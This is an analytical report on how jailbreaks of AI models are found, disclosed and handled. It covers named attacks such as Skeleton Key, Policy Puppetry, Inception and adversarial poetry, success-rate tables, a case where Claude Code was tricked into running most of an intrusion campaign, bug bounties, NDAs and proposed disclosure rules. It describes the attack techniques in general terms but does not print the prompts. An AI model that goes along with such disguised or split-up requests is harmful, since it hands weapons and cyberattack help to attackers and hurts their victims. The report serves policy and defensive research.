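Microsoft took a similar approach with Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that gets a model to answer forbidden requests with a warning instead of refusing them. Microsoft tested it on seven models in April and May 2024, told the other developers, added a filter to its own cloud service and published a description in June. The other companies therefore had less than three months' notice.

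Later that year, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tried both attacks on three models, each behind a filter that screened incoming text. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o but sometimes worked on the other two models, which were open-weight. Skeleton Key sometimes worked on all three. These results are weak evidence about the warnings, because GPT-4o may have resisted many-shot jailbreaking from the start, and Peng and colleagues had modified that attack to get past the filter.

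In April 2025, more attacks that worked on many companies' models became public within days of each other. The security company HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry, which disguises a request as a configuration file. CERT/CC issued a notice about two jailbreaks. One, called Inception, hides the request inside a fictional scenario. CERT/CC warned that almost the same wording got past the safeguards of several services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek, and considered this a systemic weakness.

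According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news summary of an account by the researcher who named Inception, Anthropic had marked the report as resolved. More than a year after the CERT/CC notice, and shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher tried exactly the same prompts on Claude and they worked. The researcher says that even a basic blocklist would have stopped them and that Anthropic didn't answer.

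This account gives only one side, and it is unclear from the summary what Claude revealed. The researcher's seven jailbreaks of various models produced answers on subjects from petrol bombs to uranium enrichment, and Anthropic's strongest filters may not cover all of those subjects. But if the account is right, neither a private report nor a public notice naming Claude led to a lasting fix, even for the original wording.

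### Results without the prompts

Some researchers publish an attack's success rate and a general description but withhold the working prompts. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues did this in November 2025 in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, which succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. When software turned 1,200 standard requests into verse, 43% succeeded, compared with about 8% in plain prose. The team notified the companies behind the models before publication and printed only a harmless example because it considered the poems too dangerous to release.

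Critics complained that nobody could check the result. The complaint was fair, because other researchers need the poems to judge whether the requests were harmful and whether the graders scored the answers correctly. The hand-written set is also small, so a model that answered 12 of the 20 poems would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78% for its answer rate.

Withholding the poems probably didn't keep the attack from many people, because anyone who has heard of the idea can write their own. It makes more sense to withhold a prompt that took skill or luck to find.

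The bug bounty programme 0DIN has a similar difficulty. Its *Public Disclosures* describes jailbreaks by type without giving the prompts, but some descriptions are specific enough that a reader could try to write a similar prompt. If an attack is simple, an attacker can learn most of the technique from any description that lets a defender recognise it.

#### A jailbreak found by accident

Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in September 2025 while working at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The work used software to generate realistic records of misbehaving AI agents, which researchers could use to build monitors. A few hours of changes turned one of the software's prompts into a template that could be used for any harmful request. Barton-Cooper had been planning to release the software, so the jailbreak could easily have become public without anyone intending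 to publish an attack.

Barton-Cooper began contacting developers that month, using official channels where they existed and personal contacts elsewhere. A report to xAI in October included redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say xAI sent only an automated reply.

In 2026, after reporting privately for most of a year, Barton-Cooper published the results and a high-level description but not the template. Barton-Cooper published because every component was already public and the results would immediately inform defenders and the public, and withheld the template because it was the dangerous part. Safety institutes and affected developers could request the full details. This partly answers the objection to the poetry study, because someone independent can check the result without the prompt becoming public. Barton-Cooper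 still worried that naming the weakest models would direct attackers to them.

The published test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks and counted an answer as a success only if an automated grader gave it a perfect score. The table shows success rates with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0% |
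| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 34.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: 20.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: 98.3% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99.4% |

A biologist who reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or wrong but still gave extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects.

It isn't clear that the private reports caused the improvements. Grok 4 was one of the easiest models to break in late 2025, and Grok 4.5 later gave only one harmful answer in 179 attempts with reasoning on and none with it off. But Barton-Cooper couldn't confirm that xAI had acted on the report. xAI seems to have strengthened its biology safeguards around that time, which would have stopped some of these requests whether or not anyone there had read the report. Anthropic's newer models also have classifiers that the older one lacked.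 Separating the effect of a report from general progress would require comparing this jailbreak with similar unreported ones.

The case also hints that others may rediscover an attack. Soon after Barton-Cooper found the template, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, independently posted an attack on GPT-5.2 that used a similar idea.

#### A private report before release

The UK AI Security Institute also keeps its methods private, but it can report a jailbreak before the model's public release. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* describes how OpenAI blocked the Institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 before launch. Ordinary customers therefore never had access to a version on which those attacks were known to work. This is the best outcome in the record for a private report, but it depended on an existing relationship with the developer, which most outside researchers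 don't have.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny, a pseudonymous X user, usually posts jailbreaks of new models soon after their release. When OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it also announced a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Pliny instead announced a jailbreak publicly, claiming to have obtained instructions for drugs, a nerve agent and malware. OpenAI had said the models did about as well as its o4-mini on standard jailbreak tests.

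The models were open-weight, so nobody could repair the copies already released. A private report could have helped OpenAI only with the next version, while the post gave other people an attack on the existing copies.

#### The Fable 5 claim

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* says Pliny described using several AI agents to write prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released the model's supposed system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it.

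Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken its safety systems. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms still worked. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past those classifiers to obtain dangerous material.

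The claim about answers from another model is plausible, because Fable 5's system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and a user could mistake its reply for Fable's. But Anthropic used a narrower definition of a jailbreak here than the one it published at the end of June. Under the June definition, getting Fable 5 past a refusal would count even if the answer was harmless, so Pliny may well have found a real jailbreak that gave attackers nothing useful.

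Screenshots could alarm people, but they didn't let anyone repeat the test or confirm which model had replied. The security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless stated as fact, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a post for 0DIN, calls Pliny's jailbreak the proximate cause of the government order that took the model offline. Willison (2026) points instead to Moussouris's account of the request to fix code. Anthropic said that day that the government's letter gave no specifics, so Pliny's post may have added to the general alarm. But the main evidence for Hall's version is that the order came a few days after Pliny's post.

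#### A technique withheld

In July 2026 Pliny announced a technique said to work on all the leading models and, unusually, decided not to publish it. The decision makes sense if the claim is true, since several companies would have had to respond at once if it were published. But without publication, outsiders can't tell whether the technique works on most dangerous requests or only gets past refusals, which is what Anthropic said the June attack did.

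*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI's tests that month found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests covered only known techniques, so they don't settle the question. An independent tester could try the technique on a fixed set of requests and publish its success rate on each model without revealing how it works.

### What can a defender do with one example?

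Supporters of disclosure say that defenders need to see attacks in order to block them. Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a defender needs. They used six types of jailbreak, including many-shot jailbreaking and Skeleton Key, and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the defender a few successful examples of each type, in some tests only one.
2. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at different harmful requests.
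3. The defender trained an input filter on the imitations together with harmless queries, and set its threshold so that it refused no more than before.
4. They tested the filter with new attacks of the same types and with variants that the defender hadn't seen, such as the same attack in a different code.

With one example of each type of jailbreak, the retrained filter cut the success rate of those types by 99.6% on average, and of the variants by 93.6%. Generating more imitations helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them generally made only a modest difference.

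Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for blocking attacks. The patterns worked well on the original types of attack but much less well on the variants, as one would expect from a method that depends on an attack's wording.

Even after a 93.6% reduction, an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all tries before the defender responds. After the response, a variant would succeed on 3.2% of tries, which gives about an 80% chance of at least one success in 50 tries if the tries are independent. For the original attack, the success rate would fall to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 tries to about 10%. Retraining the filter therefore works best if the developer also bans accounts that keep trying.

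The defender's task was also easier than in real life. The researchers had fixed the variants in advance, so no attacker searched the retrained filter for weaknesses. The defender also received confirmed jailbreaks, whereas a developer first has to notice that someone is using one. In addition, a language model judged which attacks had succeeded, and it could have misjudged some.

Later experience, including Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 and the faster repairs that the UK AI Security Institute has seen at leading developers, fits the main result fairly well. If the account of Inception is accurate, technical difficulty had little to do with why it kept working, because Anthropic already had the exact prompts.

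These results make a good case for sharing attacks with defenders but a weaker one for publishing them, because a private report gives the developer the same example that a public post would. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model would also need a working example to use this method, and it can't get one from a paper that withholds its prompts.

### How long do published prompts last?

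For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Twenty-eight accounts had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded in 95% of test attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so the 240 days don't measure how long OpenAI took to block it. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that publishing a jailbreak always leads to a quick fix. Early chatbots could do less harm than current models, so their developers may have put less effort into blocking public prompts.

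Newer models resist old attacks better, at least in 0DIN's figures. According to Hall, 130 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown interrupted the Fable 5 test, so the true number may be higher. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how harmful the answers were.

The decline is also weak evidence about the effect of publication. A jailbreak enters such a catalogue because it worked on some earlier model, and a developer that improves its safeguards in general will block many old attacks without having seen them. To find out whether publication makes jailbreaks stop working sooner, 0DIN could compare the attacks it has published with those it has kept private, matching them by age and by the models they first worked on. The company sells a tool for testing models against its catalogue, so it probably has much of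 the data.

### Who has misused jailbreaks?

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's own investigation of attacks made with its coding tool, Claude Code. In November 2025, the company reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers got past Claude's training by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and pretending to work for a security firm. Claude carried out most of the operation with little human direction. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations.

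This case shows that a jailbreak can contribute to serious crime, but not that publishing jailbreaks contributed to the crime here. Lying about one's job and splitting up a task are old forms of deception, and a well-funded group could have thought of both without reading about jailbreaks.

The evidence about less skilled groups is thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members to use jailbreaks to get help with repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. Some former members reportedly said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks, according to the same article.

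If the reports about Boko Haram are accurate, they are more relevant to publication than the espionage case, because a group that has to train its members could well benefit from a prompt somebody else wrote. But training people to use jailbreaks doesn't show that the answers were useful, or that the group couldn't have found the same information elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also don't say whether the training relied on published prompts.

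The small number of known cases doesn't show that misuse is rare. A developer can detect misuse only on its own service and may choose not to publish what it finds. Investigators may also recover the results of a crime without learning which prompts the criminals used.

Developers could measure the effect of publication more directly by searching their logs for a jailbreak before and after it became public. A rise in use would not be enough to show more misuse, because curious people and researchers also try new prompts. Developers would also have to count how many accounts used the jailbreak for plainly harmful requests and how many got a useful answer. Comparing these counts with those for similar jailbreaks that stayed private would help separate the effect of publication from a general rise in misuse. Anthropic's review after Pliny's post in June suggests that such searches are practical,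 at least for recent activity on a hosted model.

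## How can an outsider report a jailbreak today?

A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak privately must first find a company that will accept the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. Many companies market ordinary software as AI, so Piao and colleagues drew their sample from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in its security.txt file, a standard file that tells researchers where to send reports.

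Of the companies studied, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel of any kind. Another 40% paid for reports, and the rest accepted them without paying or just gave a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Their policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, and only three companies accepted reports of them. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary security problems, such as one customer getting access to another's data.

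Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. They called 46 proactive because those companies explain how to report AI flaws, and 115 silent because their policies don't address AI flaws. The other 103 are restrictive, nearly all because they have no reporting channel, and only seven explicitly reject AI reports.

A researcher can't predict from these labels what will happen to a jailbreak report. Google and Meta are among the nine most supportive companies in the study, but both exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. A silent company may still act on a report, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has done with AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. The figures date from August 2025, and the largest developers have since changed their programmes.

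### Where a report can go

A researcher may find one prompt template that gets several developers' models to answer questions about weapons and cyberattacks. At Anthropic, the right channel for reporting it depends on the subject.

For biology, the researcher can apply to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. As of May 2026, it offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic gives accepted applicants the questions and free access to a model guarded by its current classifiers. It grades their reports at its own discretion, using an internal rubric, and they all have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

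Someone outside the bounty can report a universal biology jailbreak through a public form, which Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* still offered in January 2026. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, Anthropic announced the form in May 2025 and promised to contact people within seven days if their jailbreak worked, but didn't promise payment.

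Anthropic accepts reports of other jailbreaks by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one address, and the security bounty terms it published in May 2026 give another. In both, the company asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Someone reporting a weapons jailbreak would therefore have to put a working attack, and perhaps some of the model's answers, in an ordinary email.

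The most open channel is for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic opened it as a programme on HackerOne in early July, after the government order that took the model offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the programme doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

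OpenAI also runs a biology bounty, which it made a permanent private programme in July, doubling the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. In the previous round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get answers to all five test questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed could earn the full reward.

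The two companies' bounties now cover only biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons therefore can't claim either reward unless the jailbreak also works on the biology questions.

Outside biology, OpenAI offers less than Anthropic does. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March, which mainly covers problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific, separate fix, but few jailbreaks have such a fix. In 2024 OpenAI directed reports about model behaviour to a feedback form. It also excludes jailbreaks from its policy for assigning CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for software flaws.

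Google has no dedicated channel for jailbreaks and directs users to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A separate form is for reporting unlawful content, and Google warns that it may not act on these reports. Both are designed for reporting one bad answer, so a researcher has no proper place to explain a method that produces thousands of them.

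xAI, now called SpaceXAI, pays bounties of up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws. In February 2026, it was directing jailbreak reports to a separate email address instead. xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously," but the report Barton-Cooper sent to that address in October 2025 got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence. If a company acknowledges a report and someone later misuses the jailbreak, the victims' lawyers could use the acknowledgement to show that the company knew of the danger. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this fear might discourage developers from documenting risks. Companies do have this incentive to stay silent, but there is no evidence that it affected this report. Having too few people to answer the inbox would also have led to silence, and a company that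 ignores an email still has a record of receiving it.

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A researcher can also sell a jailbreak to an outside bounty programme. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists payments of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, a small fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic might pay for a universal biology jailbreak.

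| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Pay | Confidentiality agreement | Right to publish | Right to tell other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal, biology, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic form and email | Universal biology jailbreaks by form, others by email | None advertised | None advertised | No specific terms | No specific terms |
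| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal, biology, from accepted applicants | $50,000 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Google in-product reports | Single answers | None | No | No specific terms | No specific terms |
| xAI email | Any | None advertised | None advertised | No specific terms | No specific terms |
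| Meta | Excluded | – | – | – | – |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who isn't in a bounty program, or won't sign an NDA, has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. That claim seems too strong for Anthropic, which has had a public form and an email address. But neither comes with the terms a researcher would want. For example, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but makes that promise in policies for technical security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that they have needed personal contacts inside companies to get their findings noticed, and most researchers don't have such contacts.

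### Google's reasons for not paying

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounties since 2023, when it first offered rewards for flaws in its generative AI products. Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks of any model, so stopping them all may be impossible.

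The first reason makes sense for an ordinary bounty, where the typical victim is another user of the product. It doesn't fit dangerous knowledge well, because the people harmed by a weapon or a cyberattack may never have used the model.

Duplicates are a harder problem to dismiss. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in a random search, and many of them may have been variations on a few ideas. If Google paid for each, it could pay many times for one weakness. If it paid only for the first, it would have to explain to the other finders why theirs didn't count. Anthropic limits its rewards to jailbreaks it considers novel, which solves the problem for the company but leaves researchers with another decision they can't check.

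Reports can also be hard to verify. Brown and Jaycox describe how difficult it is to tell a mistaken report from one about a problem that happens once in a hundred tries. If a prompt works 1% of the time, a reviewer who tries it 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it work, and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. OpenAI avoids this problem for reports of hijacked agents by requiring the attack to work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that one success may be all that a terrorist group needs. This is a fair objection to ignoring unreliable attacks, but a company with limited staff still has good reason to check the reliable ones first.

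A single competition can also produce more breaks than any company could have people review carefully. Google received just over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led to a fix. Gray Swan's November competition produced more than 157,000 breaks, over a thousand times as many.

A company can deal with this by accepting only universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects and testing them on a fixed set of questions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. A reviewer should rarely need hundreds of tries to confirm a universal jailbreak.

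Google kept the exclusion when it launched a new AI bounty in October 2025, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. By then it argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, and the experiments by Peng and colleagues support them, at least for known types of attack. Even if Google is right about how long a full solution takes, it could use a report to block one dangerous technique in the meantime.

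Most of Google's reasons also concern payment. A company that doesn't pay for jailbreaks doesn't need to decide who found one first, and it could still provide a form for describing the method and have someone read the reports. Anthropic's cyber programme operates without rewards. Brown and Jaycox did say that Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, but these wouldn't help someone who finds a jailbreak by accident.

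### The dispute over confidentiality

The agreements for the two biology bounties are very broad. Members of Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers and models, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

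Developers have good reasons to want some of this secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak before the fix gives it to attackers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. The test questions would be less useful if everyone knew them, and details of a classifier could help people get past it. A prompt may be worth keeping secret even after the fix, because a fix that stops most uses of a technique may miss some variants.

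None of these reasons requires a researcher to hide that a safeguard failed, when it failed, or how long the repair took. Those facts are of little use to an attacker, but a customer or a government may need them. Under the present terms, a company can announce that its model survived a bounty, but a participant who disagrees can't publish the evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

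Moussouris, who also built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why researchers would promise silence "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" when they might earn nothing. Bounty participants can do a lot of work without being paid, because the company alone decides whether a jailbreak qualifies. Users of the forum Hacker News made the same complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. A participant whose report OpenAI rejects can't appeal and still can't publish. One user with a strong interest in the subject wrote that an NDA "in this area is a lot to ask".

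The companies already manage with less secrecy in their other programmes. Google requires anyone who wants a reward for an ordinary bug to give reasonable notice before publishing, but Brown and Jaycox summarise its position as "we buy bugs, not silence". In its policy for security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them only to coordinate the timing. Weapons jailbreaks are more dangerous to publish than most software bugs, which justifies stricter rules about the prompts and answers. But Anthropic's cyber programme also deals with dangerous material and allows publication.

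Strict agreements may also drive people away. An NDA is more likely to deter an academic who needs to publish, or someone who wants credit and can get it immediately by posting on X, than a malicious researcher. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market, but an NDA is unlikely to stop that person from reporting it instead if the pay is good.

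#### When several developers are affected

Confidentiality causes the most trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. In its policy for security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to each affected company and promises that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". But it bars participants in its biology bounty from revealing any jailbreak outside the programme. A participant whose technique also works on GPT-5.6 has reason to think both that telling OpenAI is encouraged and that it would breach the contract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous under both companies' agreements.

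The participant could ask for permission, but the other models stay exposed during the wait. Notifying the other companies before joining a bounty would probably be safer, though that isn't possible for someone who discovers the technique while taking part.

Developers could share the jailbreak with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the finder can't check whether a company has shared the jailbreak under this agreement, or warn the others if it hasn't.

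Reporting is also difficult when a product is built on another company's model. Someone who jailbreaks a shopping assistant may not know which model it uses, and the shop can't retrain that model. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers mention AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. The company the researcher can identify is therefore often less prepared to handle the report.

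### Can a researcher get into trouble?

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's usage policy, because the researcher has to ask for things the policy forbids. The most likely penalty is losing the account. Developers watch for users who repeatedly request dangerous material, and a careful researcher who tries hundreds of variations looks much like an attacker. A ban can end the research and may also cut off an account the researcher needs for other work.

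Lawsuits and prosecution are less likely but more serious. The two American laws that come up most often are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around technical locks that protect copyrighted works. Congress passed both long before large language models existed, and neither clearly covers typing an unusual prompt into one's own account. The developer gave the researcher access, and the prompt doesn't open anyone else's files. A company could still argue that breaking its terms ended the authorisation, or that a safeguard is a kind of lock. The risk that a court would agree may deter researchers who don't have a lawyer.

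Company policies seldom make this clearer. Piao and colleagues found that only 9% of policies that don't mention AI named a specific law. Others told researchers to obey "all applicable laws", which is little help to someone who doesn't know how the laws apply.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI flaws include one, compared with 18% of other policies. Jailbreak research has less protection than the first figure suggests, because a safe harbour normally covers only research that the policy allows, and many of these policies exclude jailbreaks.

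Anthropic's disclosure policy has this gap. The company promises not to sue people who follow the policy, but the policy's list of exclusions includes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". A few lines later, Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email. A researcher who does so can't be sure that the promise applies. Anthropic may well not intend to sue anyone who helps it, and it could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says the promise covers these reports.

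The promise is also limited even for ordinary security research. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. Researchers must have complied with all applicable laws, so anyone unsure whether their testing was legal can't be sure they're protected. The promise covers legal action by Anthropic but not the loss of an account, and Anthropic can't promise that prosecutors or other companies won't take legal action against the researcher.

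OpenAI made a clearer commitment in 2024, when it extended its safe harbour to model-behaviour research that followed its bounty policy, even though it wouldn't pay for the results. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's 2026 Safety Bug Bounty follows the rules of its security bounty, with some additions. But jailbreaks are outside the newer programme's scope, so research on them is less certain to have the same protection.

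Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Brown and Jaycox explain that this allows journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons. The exception reduces the risk of breaking Google's rules, but it isn't a promise not to sue. People who join xAI's bounty do so at their own risk, and the terms generally limit the damages they could recover from the company to $200.

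Participants in the private bounties have the clearest permission to attack a model, since Anthropic gives them a special version for authorised red-teaming. In return, they sign an NDA and give up their freedom to publish. A researcher who wants to keep that freedom usually has to test without explicit permission. Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't require an NDA, but it covers only that subject and one named model.

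## Which reporting rules have been proposed, and what would they fix?

Proposals for better jailbreak reporting mostly share the same outline. A finder files a report, someone confirms it, every affected developer hears about it, and the public learns something after a fix or a deadline. The main disagreement is over who should run the process: developers, the organisations that test their models, an independent clearinghouse or a government.

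### Developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for four changes that each developer could make now:

- confidentiality agreements that cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and let them tell governments and other affected developers
- a public rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to judge whether a jailbreak counts as severe
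- reporting programmes that stay open all year and cover weapons as well as cyberattacks
- routine sharing of jailbreak data and defences between companies.

Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with the developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in its published statistics. These rules would address the worst features of current bounties, permanent silence and grades that outsiders can't check.

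These proposals are all voluntary, and the companies that would have to change most have shown the least interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely partly on reputation to persuade them, but poor marks are already public. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. A more promising suggestion is for each company to commit to adopting a shared severity scale if its competitors do, so that none has to fear being the only one that publishes its failures.

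Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum addresses a different problem. A finder who reports a jailbreak to only one company leaves the others exposed. If that company passes the jailbreak on, the other members can test their own models and block it. The finder has no role after the first report, and the arrangement does not lead to publication.

It is hard to know how much the forum's members share. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. The members may do so confidentially, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how often members use the agreement. Companies outside the forum wouldn't benefit even if members used it often.

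### Evaluators

Organisations that test models also set their own rules for disclosing the jailbreaks they find. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy treats a finding as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that the flaw is undesirable, if attackers could soon do concrete harm with it and would gain meaningful uplift, and if a specific fix is feasible. This includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

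For these flaws, Transluce generally tells the developer first. It may also tell other developers whose models could be affected and the companies that host those models. It then publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

The remaining findings are behavioural flaws, such as a model flattering users, manipulating them or handling mental health badly. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing these. Secrecy is less useful for such flaws because disclosing them gives attackers little help and may help customers choose a safer product. A single rule for both kinds of finding would either delay useful warnings or release dangerous attacks too early.

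The condition that a fix be feasible fits jailbreaks badly. A developer that shares Google's view of how long fixes take could say that a universal jailbreak isn't a security vulnerability, although Transluce names it as one. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model, either. Transluce handles open-weight models with an exception that lets it withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially where nobody can patch the model. This gives a sensible result, but the severity of the harm would be a better test than whether a fix exists.

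Another exception, which is harder to defend, is that Transluce may sign a confidentiality agreement that overrides the policy in return for privileged access to a model. Evaluators with the best access are probably the most likely to find serious jailbreaks, so this exception weakens the policy in the cases where disclosure matters most. Transluce would presumably answer that it couldn't get such access otherwise, and it promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows. An evaluator could still refuse any contract that forbids it from warning other affected developers.

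Transluce may also withhold advance notice from developers that offer no safe harbour or that retaliate against researchers. This gives developers a reason to protect researchers, but other people can be harmed if an attack becomes public before it is fixed.

The policy is meant to satisfy requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. According to Transluce, the requirement is for evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. Outsiders can then check an evaluator's conduct against its promises. But two evaluators could set very different deadlines and both comply, so developers and customers still have to read each policy.

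The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. But according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the paper allows "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as how a jailbreak works.

### An independent clearinghouse

An evaluator's policy doesn't help a student who happens to find a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that AI needed a structured disclosure process like the one for software vulnerabilities, but adapted to machine learning and covering more than security. A paper by 34 authors developed the idea the following year, and *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises that paper.

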